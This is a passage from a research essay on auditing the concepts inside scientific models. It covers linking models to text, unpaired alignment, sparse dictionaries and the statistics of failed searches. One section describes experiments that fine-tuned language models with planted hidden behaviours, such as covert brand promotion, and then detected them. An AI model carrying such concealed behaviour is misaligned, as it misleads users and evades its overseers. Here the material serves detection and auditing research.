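Some methods of linking a scientific model to text need far fewer pairs. *Platonic Reasoning* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) keeps the scientific model and the text encoder fixed and connects them with only a linear map, fitted on ten pairs of physical simulations and descriptions. For a new simulation, the system finds the five descriptions closest to the simulation's mapped activations and gives them to a language model, which answers questions about the simulation. The system scored 66.2 on open questions, compared with 51.3 for vision-language models fine-tuned on the same pairs. With five random descriptions, the score fell to 36.4, so the map evidently carried information about the simulation. However, the researchers used a few hundred more pairs to choose the settings, so ten pairs would not have been enough to build the system.

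In *What Matters for Cross-Modal Alignment*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) connected a model of chest CT scans to a language model in a similar way. They fitted a linear map from scans to radiology reports, then trained a classifier on report text alone to recognise 18 medical findings. With 200 scan-report pairs to fit the map, the classifier scored 0.754 on mapped scans (0.5 is chance), compared with 0.733 for a model trained on scans and reports from about 20,000 patients. With 5,994 pairs, it scored 0.824.

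The number of pairs needed depends on how strongly the two models agree. If each model's activations are reduced to their d main directions, a shared direction with correlation c becomes detectable only with more than

n = d(1 + 1/c²)

pairs. Sun and colleagues used 64 directions, and the strongest correlation between scans and reports was 0.87, which gives a threshold of about 149 pairs. A concept with a correlation of 0.3 would need about 775. An auditor with only a few pairs will therefore find the concepts that both models represent most clearly and miss the rest.

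Descriptions also rarely identify a single item. Koepke and colleagues point out that a caption can fit many images, and an image can have many captions. The description "binds zinc" fits thousands of proteins, so pairing it with one of them gives the bridge little information about what distinguishes that protein from the others.

### What no number of pairs can supply

Balestriero and LeCun prove a limit that applies to any bridge to text. If g is the scientific model's activation vector for an item and t is the item's description, the most that any text encoder can match is

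b(t) = E[g | t]

which is the average activation over all the items that the description could refer to.

For example, suppose a model represents an object's shape with one number and its colour with another, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. If descriptions mention only shape, and colour doesn't depend on shape, the word "cube" predicts the first number exactly, but the best prediction for the second is always 0. More pairs wouldn't improve that prediction, because the descriptions contain no information about colour.

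If people have never noticed a concept, text can predict it only through something else that tends to occur with it, so the auditor is likely to give the concept that other thing's name.

### Aligning models without pairs

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did without pairs altogether. Their method, vec2vec, translates between text embedding models, which turn a whole passage into one vector. It learns from two collections of vectors, one from each model, computed from different passages. One translator, F₁, turns vectors from model 1 into vectors for model 2, and another, F₂, does the reverse. Both go through a shared space. The training objective has four parts:

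- **Realism.** Separate networks try to tell translated vectors from real ones, and the translators learn to fool them.
- **Reconstruction.** A vector that goes into the shared space and back to its own model's space should come back unchanged.
- **Round trips.** A vector translated into the other model's space and back should return to where it started. The loss is ‖F₂(F₁(x)) − x‖² + ‖F₁(F₂(y)) − y‖², where x and y are vectors from the two models.
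- **Geometry.** Translation should preserve how similar the vectors are to one another.

A translator could satisfy the first three losses and still be wrong. It might turn passages about sport into vectors for cooking, and passages about cooking into vectors for sport, as long as the other translator undid the swap. The geometry loss penalises this if sport and cooking differ in how similar they are to other subjects. When Jha and colleagues removed either the geometry loss or the round-trip loss for one pair of models, the share of passages matched correctly fell from 91% to zero.

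With the full objective, the translated vector was closest to the correct vector out of 8,192 candidates in 82–100% of cases, across 20 combinations of source and target model. Six of those combinations were easy because the models had the same underlying architecture and their vectors matched almost perfectly without translation, so the other 14 are better evidence. Accuracy varied more on medical records, from 1% to 100%. It was also lower for translation to or from CLIP's space, at 0–72%, even though the inputs were still text.

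*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) replaced the translators with a linear map. The method groups each model's vectors into clusters and matches the clusters by their similarities. Suppose that in one model, clusters A and B have a similarity of 0.8, B and C 0.3, and A and C 0.1. In the other model, clusters 2 and 3 have a similarity of 0.8, 1 and 3 have 0.3, and 1 and 2 have 0.1. The only pairing that fits is A with 2, B with 3 and C with 1. These matches provide a rough map, which the method then refines. It was 96–100% accurate for the same 20 combinations, and each run took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor.

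But every model in both studies embedded text, and the training passages came from one collection of questions and Wikipedia answers, so the two sets of vectors covered the same subjects in the same proportions. A protein database and the literature on proteins cover their subjects in different proportions, because biologists write far more about some proteins than others.

*Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to images and captions. On average, 15.4% of the wrong candidates were closer than the right one, compared with 50% by chance. Among 8,192 captions, that would put about 1,260 ahead of the correct one. The alignment captured the type of scene or object but seldom the exact item. The method also aligned brain scans from different people (3.3%) and two kinds of genetic measurement from blood cells (8.9%).

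Across pairs of models from seven scientific fields, alignment was better when the models had a higher score on CKA, a measure of similarity. But calculating CKA requires matched items, and Schnaus and colleagues say that nobody can yet reliably tell from unpaired data whether two models are similar enough to align. An auditor without matched items would therefore get a mapping between the models without knowing whether to trust it.

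### Why alignment fails on medical scans

Sun and colleagues tested alignment without paired examples on five datasets. It succeeded on COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, but failed on the other four, one each of photographs, environmental sounds, chest X-rays and CT scans. For CT, they tried 56 combinations of models and text, and none did much better than chance. When they applied the report classifier to scans mapped this way, it scored 0.478, slightly below chance.

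The CT and text models shared information, with a correlation of 0.87. But in the combination that Sun and colleagues examined most closely, the shared directions accounted for only 8% of the variation in the scan model's activations. Matching methods that don't use paired examples compare distances between items, and 92% of the squared distance between scans came from things the reports didn't reflect.

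To test this explanation, Sun and colleagues used paired data to find the shared directions, then stretched them eightfold. This multiplies the variance along those directions by 64, so directions with 8% of the total variance would end up with about 85%. Alignment then worked on all four datasets where it had failed, once the researchers corrected some reversed directions. When they shrank the shared directions in COCO to a quarter of their size, alignment failed there too. This is strong evidence for the explanation, but it doesn't give an auditor a way to work without paired data, which was needed to find the directions to stretch.

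A map can find the direction for fluid around the lungs but reverse it, so that scans with no fluid get the label for a large amount. Skewed data can reveal this mistake, because if most patients have little fluid and a few have a lot, the reversed map predicts that most have a lot. Sun and colleagues could correct the directions this way for CT scans and chest X-rays without paired examples.

### Matching compared with expert annotation

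The alternative is to compare latents directly with annotations, for example by calculating F1 scores against Swiss-Prot. The two routes differ in several ways:

| | Expert annotation | Matching to a text model |
|---|---|---|
| Main cost | Years of curation | A labelled dictionary and, in most fields, paired descriptions |
| Coverage | Concepts in the database | Concepts that people write about and that the pairs reflect |
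| Concept nobody has named | Usually no label | The nearest known label, unless a threshold rejects it |
| Typical errors | Labels that are too broad or too narrow | Labels for related concepts, or reversed directions |
| Way to catch a wrong label | Annotated items held out from the labelling | New items on which the rival labels disagree |

Computing time matters little for either route. Sun and colleagues' whole procedure took about a minute on four processor cores. The greater effort is the human work of producing the annotations or descriptions, and for proteins both often come from the same databases.

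Matching could label concepts that Swiss-Prot's annotations leave out, such as laboratories, instruments and authors, because a text model has probably learned about them. But a bridge can connect these concepts to the scientific model only if the paired descriptions mention them or something correlated with them.

Dalal and colleagues compared three methods of labelling the 64 neurons in an image network that sorts photographs into ten types of scene. One was CLIP-Dissect, and the other two used human annotations of the objects in each photograph. Concept Induction searched a hierarchy of about 2 million Wikipedia categories for one that fit the photographs activating a neuron, and GPT-4 suggested a label based on the lists of objects. To test each label, the researchers searched for it on Google Images. The label passed if the neuron fired on at least 80% of the new images and responded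 significantly more strongly to them than to images for other labels.

| Method | Neurons with a label that passed | Different labels |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Induction | 19 | 19 |
| GPT-4 with annotations | 25 | 12 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 8 | 5 |

Annotation did better here, though CLIP-Dissect had a much smaller list of possible labels than Concept Induction. The test was also lenient about neurons that fired on images for other labels. For example, the neuron labelled "cross walk" fired on 89% of crosswalk images, but also on 29% of images for other labels.

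### An artefact with the wrong name

Matching is especially likely to go wrong when a measurement artefact accompanies a real phenomenon. Suppose a model learns from 10,000 chest X-rays, and the hospital uses a portable machine for patients who are too ill to leave their beds. The machine prints a small marker in the corner of each image. These patients often have fluid around their lungs:

| | Fluid | No fluid |
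|---|---|---|
| Portable machine | 900 | 600 |
| Fixed machine | 100 | 8,400 |

One of the model's latents fires on the marker, which appears on all 1,500 portable scans. The auditor compares this latent with those of a text model given the radiologists' reports. The reports always mention fluid when it is present, but only 150 of them mention the portable machine. The latent has a correlation of 0.70 with the text model's "fluid" latent but only 0.29 with its "portable X-ray" latent, so the auditor labels it "fluid around the lungs".

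Expert annotation could produce the same mistake. If the annotations list only medical findings, "fluid" has a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.9, so its F1 score is 0.72, well above Simon and Zou's threshold of 0.5. If the hospital also recorded which machine took each scan, "portable machine" would score 1 and the auditor would get the right answer.

Matching would also succeed if every report named the machine. Balestriero and LeCun similarly point out that a watermark counts as part of what images and text share if captions name the stock-photo site it comes from. So whether an artefact gets its own name depends on whether people write about it.

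The auditor could catch the error by looking at the scans for which the two explanations predict different results. The latent fires on all 600 portable scans without fluid and on none of the 100 fixed-machine scans with fluid. If the collection had no such scans, the auditor could paint over the marker and see whether the latent stopped firing. Neither check is difficult, but the auditor first has to suspect that the latent is responding to the type of machine, and a correlation of 0.70 gives little reason to suspect that.

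### Testing both routes on one scientific model

None of the studies of scientific models described so far labelled the same model's latents by both routes and compared the results, though such a study may exist. ESM-2 would be a good choice for this comparison because Simon and Zou have already compared its latents with Swiss-Prot. Researchers could fit a bridge using descriptions from research papers, which would keep Swiss-Prot's wording out of the matching. They could then count how often the matched label agreed with the Swiss-Prot concept.

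They could also repeat Rao and colleagues' experiment with "bridge" by removing some concepts, such as the Nudix box, from the text model's dictionary. A trustworthy method would leave signal 939 unlabelled. If it confidently labelled the signal "metal binding" or "hydrolase", the researchers would know that it can give a concept missing from the dictionary the name of another concept.

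## What an audit could conclude about a science-only model

Auditing a science-only model this way would require building a labelled dictionary, connecting the new model to it, and examining whatever the dictionary does not cover. The closest existing test is *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, which carried out all three steps and planted behaviours to see whether the method would find them. The audited model could read the same text as the models that supplied the labels, an advantage that an audit of a protein model would lack.

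### A fifth model attached to four

The researchers used five open language models with 7–9 billion parameters, one each from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Gemma and OLMo families. They left out Mistral, trained a joint dictionary of 65,536 latents on the other four (the panel), and treated Mistral as a new arrival. They then repeated the procedure with Qwen left out. It has four steps:

1. Run the panel models on a text and combine their activations into one sparse code, z. A language model describes each latent, and later audits reuse the description.
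2. Run the new model on the same text, record its activations h, and fit a linear decoder D so that Dz is close to h. Every labelled latent now has a direction in the new model.
3. Calculate the residual, r = h − Dz.
4. Train a second dictionary on the residual.

The auditor has to run the panel on every text, because the new model has no encoder of its own and the code always comes from the panel.

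The labelled dictionary left 31–53% of the variance unexplained in the panel models, and 59% in Mistral and 73% in Qwen, which were outside the panel. Qwen's figure was 53% when it was in the panel, so leaving it out accounts for much of the shortfall. When the dictionary's reconstruction replaced a model's activations, the probability of the correct next token fell to about three-quarters of its original value for Mistral and about a third for Qwen (geometric averages). All these models are of similar size and learned from human text, yet the labelled latents still left over half the variance unexplained in each new one.

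The researchers then fine-tuned copies of Mistral and Qwen to promote a fictional dessert brand, argue for Ptolemy's epicycles, or insert advocacy for the Flying Spaghetti Monster. For each altered model, they fitted the decoder on neutral text and collected answers to two sets of prompts, one that brought out the planted behaviour and one that didn't. They trained the second dictionary on the residuals from these answers and ranked its latents by how much more strongly they fired on the first set than on the second. A latent for the planted behaviour ranked first in all six paired runs, three for each model family.

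For comparison, they trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder on each altered Mistral model, and a crosscoder on each altered model paired with Llama. The best relevant latent ranked 12th on average in the autoencoders and 9th in the crosscoders. They did not run these comparisons on Qwen. Subtracting the directions of the top six residual latents while a model wrote its answers stopped the planted behaviour completely, but it could also make the answers generic.

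### How hard was the test?

The ranking used answers that showed the planted behaviour. The test therefore shows that the method can trace a behaviour to a latent when the auditor already knows which prompts produce it. An auditor of a science-only model may have no such prompts.

The ranks also make the comparison with the other two methods look clearer than it is. For the dessert brand, the residual dictionary was trained on about 17,000 token positions, nearly 10,000 of them from answers to the prompts that triggered the promotion, while the other dictionaries were trained on 400 million tokens. The researchers credit the better rank to the subtraction of shared features, but the concentrated training data could also explain it. Training an ordinary autoencoder on the same answers would separate the two explanations. The other methods' top latents were also at least as specific to the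 planted behaviour, firing about 10 times as strongly on it as on the controls (medians of 9.7 and 10.7, against 8.5 for the residual dictionary).

Planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models narrowly trained in this way. Comparing their activations with those of the original models revealed the training objective, even on unrelated text, and the traces completely overpowered those of ordinary chat training. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found that the training method strongly affects how easily researchers can interpret a planted behaviour. A concept that a protein model learned gradually from millions of sequences could be much harder to isolate.

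The researchers also tested political prompts without planting anything, and found a group of latents in Qwen's residual dictionary for emergency powers, the suspension of media during unrest, and law-and-order arguments that give less weight to individual rights. Suppressing these latents reduced Qwen's refusals on one set of political prompts from 100% to 64%. The researchers stress that this result depends on which models are in the panel. If the panel had included models closer to Qwen, the shared dictionary might have absorbed the same latents, and they would not have stood out.

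### A target that shares no text with the panel

Suppose the auditor attaches ESM-2 to the same dictionary. The language models represent a protein sequence as little more than a string of letters. If their code contained nothing about the protein, the best Dz would be ESM-2's average activation, and the residual would be h minus that average. The second dictionary would then be an ordinary dictionary for ESM-2. Its latents would have no labels, because residual latents inherit no descriptions from the panel. The auditor would have to explain and test each one, just as they would without the shared dictionary.

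In practice, the code would explain some of the variance in ESM-2's activations. The panel probably has latents that fire on the letter C, and these would help predict ESM-2's activations at cysteine, which is also written as C. An auditor who saw that the labelled latents explained 20% of the variance might consider this a partial success, even though the latents had mainly captured which letter was at each position.

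A latent's presence in the residual would also no longer mark it as unusual, because almost everything ESM-2 has learned about proteins would be outside the panel. In the altered Mistral models, by contrast, subtracting what the panel shared removed a lot of ordinary language processing, which may have helped the planted behaviour stand out.

A panel of protein models would suit ESM-2 better. Biologists' annotations could supply the labels, and the residual would again isolate what was peculiar to the new model. But the researchers warn that this method treats anything all the panel models share as normal. If every protein model had learned to recognise particular laboratories from the same public databases, the features for doing so would be in the shared dictionary and would not appear in the residual.

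### Present, absent, or all accounted for

An auditor needs very different amounts of evidence to claim that a model has a particular concept, that it lacks one, or that every concept in it has a name.

A single well-tested latent can establish that a concept is present. Suppose a search finds a concept 30% of the time when the model has it and raises a false alarm 5% of the time when it doesn't. If the auditor starts with a 50% probability that the concept is present, finding it raises that probability to 86%. If the auditor starts at 5%, finding it raises the probability only to 24%, so the auditor needs to test the latent further, both on new inputs and by editing the activations.

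Chess has good examples of such findings. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be predicted accurately from its activations. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, however, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy depended on the layer. In another strong chess network, they could read concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but only 50–65% in the deeper ones. They interpret this as a drift towards less human representations. Whatever the cause, a concept that an auditor finds in an early layer may have little to do with how the model finally chooses its output.

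Showing that everything in the model has a name is far harder, because the dictionary would have to contain every feature and every label would have to be right. Most latents in protein models don't yet match any known concept, and a good reconstruction doesn't show that the dictionary is complete. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four types of autoencoder on artificial activations generated from 3,200 known features that varied widely in how often they occurred. Each type explained about 71% of the variance, but the top-k version recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most frequent.

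Plausible labels are not enough either. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a real language model, holding some of the autoencoders' weights at or near random values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. An auditor could therefore have a convincing description for nearly every latent in a dictionary even if its directions were largely arbitrary.

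The auditor could make a more modest claim by keeping only the labelled part of the activations, discarding the rest, and reporting how much the model's average loss rose. But an average can easily hide a rare feature. If a feature matters on one input in 10,000, and losing it raises the loss there by 5, the average loss rises by only 0.0005.

### What a failed search is worth

To claim that a concept is absent, the auditor has to rely on a search that found nothing. How much that shows depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Let p be the probability that the model has the concept before the search, r the chance that the dictionary recovers it, and m the chance that matching then finds it. If there are no false alarms, the probability after a failed search is

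P(present | nothing found) = p(1 − rm) / (1 − prm)

Suppose p = 50%, r = 60% and m = 50%. If the concept is present, the search would find it only 30% of the time, so a failure lowers the probability of presence from 50% to 0.35/0.85, or 41%. The table gives the result for other values, all with p = 50%.

| Chance the dictionary recovers the concept | Chance matching then finds it | Probability of presence after a failed search |
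|---|---|---|
| 8% | 50% | 49% |
| 43% | 50% | 44% |
| 60% | 50% | 41% |
| 90% | 90% | 16% |
| 98% | 98% | 4% |

The first two rows use recovery rates similar to those in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data. A 60% chance of recovery is not pessimistic for real models. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but a 34-million-latent dictionary for the model had latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

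Repeating the search has limited value. Some concepts may be out of reach for every dictionary of a given type, perhaps because they are too rare. A dictionary trained from a new seed can still recover latents that an earlier one missed, and *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that autoencoders which function alike need not learn the same features. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of success, nine failures in a row would bring the probability that the model has the concept below 5%. But if the 40% chance of non-recovery came entirely from concepts that no such dictionary can recover, no number of repeats could bring that probability below 0.2/0.7, or 29%.

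### Looking for knowledge about people

Both r and m would probably be low in the search that matters most for a model like STEM AI. For example, an auditor might want to know whether a model trained on molecules has learned to recognise authors. Blevins and Quigley showed that a molecule's structure contains clues to who published it.

Recovery would be difficult because the dictionary is least likely to include rare concepts. In the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, a concept that appeared once in a billion tokens would have needed a dictionary with roughly a billion active latents to get its own latent. A feature for one research group's habits might be useful on very few molecules. Matching would be difficult because descriptions of molecules seldom name their authors. If the chance of recovery (r) were 30% and the chance of matching (m) were 20%, a failed search would lower the probability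 that the model has such a feature only from 50% to 48%.

The auditor can do better by looking for authors directly. ChEMBL links molecules to publications, so the auditor could train a probe to predict the author from the model's activations. This fits Peng and colleagues' argument that sparse autoencoders are not the best tool for finding a concept someone can specify in advance. They cite an evaluation on 113 classification tasks in which classifiers trained on latents did no better than those trained on the original activations. One reason is that a dictionary's reconstruction always leaves something out. If a probe had a 90% chance of detecting knowledge of authors, a failure to detect it would lower the probability that the model has this knowledge from 50% to 9%.

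A successful probe would be harder to interpret. Some authors can be identified from structure alone, so a probe could identify them from any model that preserves enough of that structure, even if the model has no concept of an author. The auditor would need to show that the probe does better on the trained model than on an untrained one, and that changing activations along the probe's direction alters the model's predictions.

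Knowledge about people could also include many separate concepts, such as authors, laboratories, the fashions of a particular decade, or what reviewers tend to approve of. Suppose the auditor has reduced the probability that the model has each of ten such concepts to 5%, and that these probabilities are independent. The model still has about a 40% chance of having at least one. To conclude that a model knows nothing about people, the auditor therefore needs much stronger evidence on each concept than they would need to conclude that the model lacks any one of them.

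Researchers could estimate the product of r and m by experiment, though nobody can calculate either from first principles. They could train some copies of a molecular model so that recognising authors improved its predictions, leave other copies alone, and give them all to an auditor who doesn't know which are which. The share of altered copies the auditor identified would estimate rm, and the share of unaltered copies the auditor wrongly flagged would give the false-alarm rate. Since narrow training makes planted knowledge artificially easy to detect, the researchers should mix in as much ordinary data as they can and try several training methods.

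### Concepts without a human name

A science-only model might also have concepts that nobody has thought of. An auditor would not know to look for these, and no reference model could supply names for them.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for such concepts in chess. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations. The researchers took positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, preferred different moves. For each position they compared the activations z⁺ along the continuation AlphaZero favoured with the activations z⁻ along inferior ones, and looked for the sparsest vector v that satisfied

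v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻

at every step. Such a vector represents something that AlphaZero's plan increases or preserves. (They reversed the inequality to find things that a plan avoids.)

Two filters removed most of the vectors. The first tested whether a concept could be taught. The researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final one on less than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on the rest. This removed 97.6% of the concepts. The second filter tested for novelty, keeping a concept only if its vector could be reconstructed better from the activations for AlphaZero's own games than from those for human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. The novelty test is indirect, because a concept that grandmasters understand but rarely get to use could also pass it.

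Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the concepts without seeing any labels for them. Each attempted a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

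The players' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Their scores improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept. The sample is tiny, and the new puzzles may have been easier. Seeing AlphaZero's solutions may also simply have encouraged the players to look for stranger moves. A comparison group that studied solutions unrelated to the tested concepts would have helped to rule this out.

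One of AlphaZero's concepts shows the problem with labels. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then retreats it to the square where the grandmaster had wanted to put it originally. The advanced pawn weakens Black's king just enough to make a later queen sacrifice work. In another puzzle for the same concept, White makes a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. The researchers concede that it isn't obvious what the two have in common. They measured which known concepts tended to occur with this one, and found links to "space" and "recapture". An auditor who matched it to a model of human chess might well choose one of those names, which would be related but would miss what was new about the concept.

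The grandmasters' results suggest that people can learn something of a concept from examples even when nobody can name it. An auditor could try the same with a latent in a molecular model. Chemists would study molecules that activate the latent, then predict which new molecules will. If they succeeded, they would have understood something about the latent, even without a name for it. But chess suits this method unusually well, because AlphaZero plays better than any person, so its moves can serve as the answers, and grandmasters already learn from puzzles. A chemist could learn to predict when a latent activates and still not know whether it corresponds to anything real about molecules.

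### Are partial labels useful or misleading?

An auditor of a science-only model will therefore end up with a dictionary in which some latents have good labels, some have bad ones and many have none. Peng and colleagues give the best argument that such a dictionary is still worth having. They argue that sparse autoencoders are most useful for discovering unknown concepts, rather than for acting on known ones. In one of their examples, researchers use latents to find concepts that predict how many people click on a headline. An auditor could similarly look for latents in a molecular model that predict the model's mistakes, or the year a molecule was published. This may pick out twenty latents from ten thousand, and the auditor then has to explain only those twenty.

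Imperfect labels can also save effort. If a latent is labeled "metal binding" but fires only on one kind of zinc site, a biologist still knows which experiments to try.

The counterargument is that a wrong label makes a latent less likely to be examined, because auditors with limited time will concentrate on latents without labels. This matters most for a latent that tracks a laboratory's habits, which could be labeled as whatever the laboratory studies and mistaken for ordinary biology.

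Labelled latents are also an unrepresentative sample, because they tend to be the ones that activate often and match catalogued concepts. A long list of harmless labels is therefore weak evidence that the unlabelled latents are harmless. Partial labels are most useful for deciding what to test next. Before using them to decide what to skip, an auditor should test a random sample of the labelled latents on inputs where each label and its most worrying alternative predict different activations.
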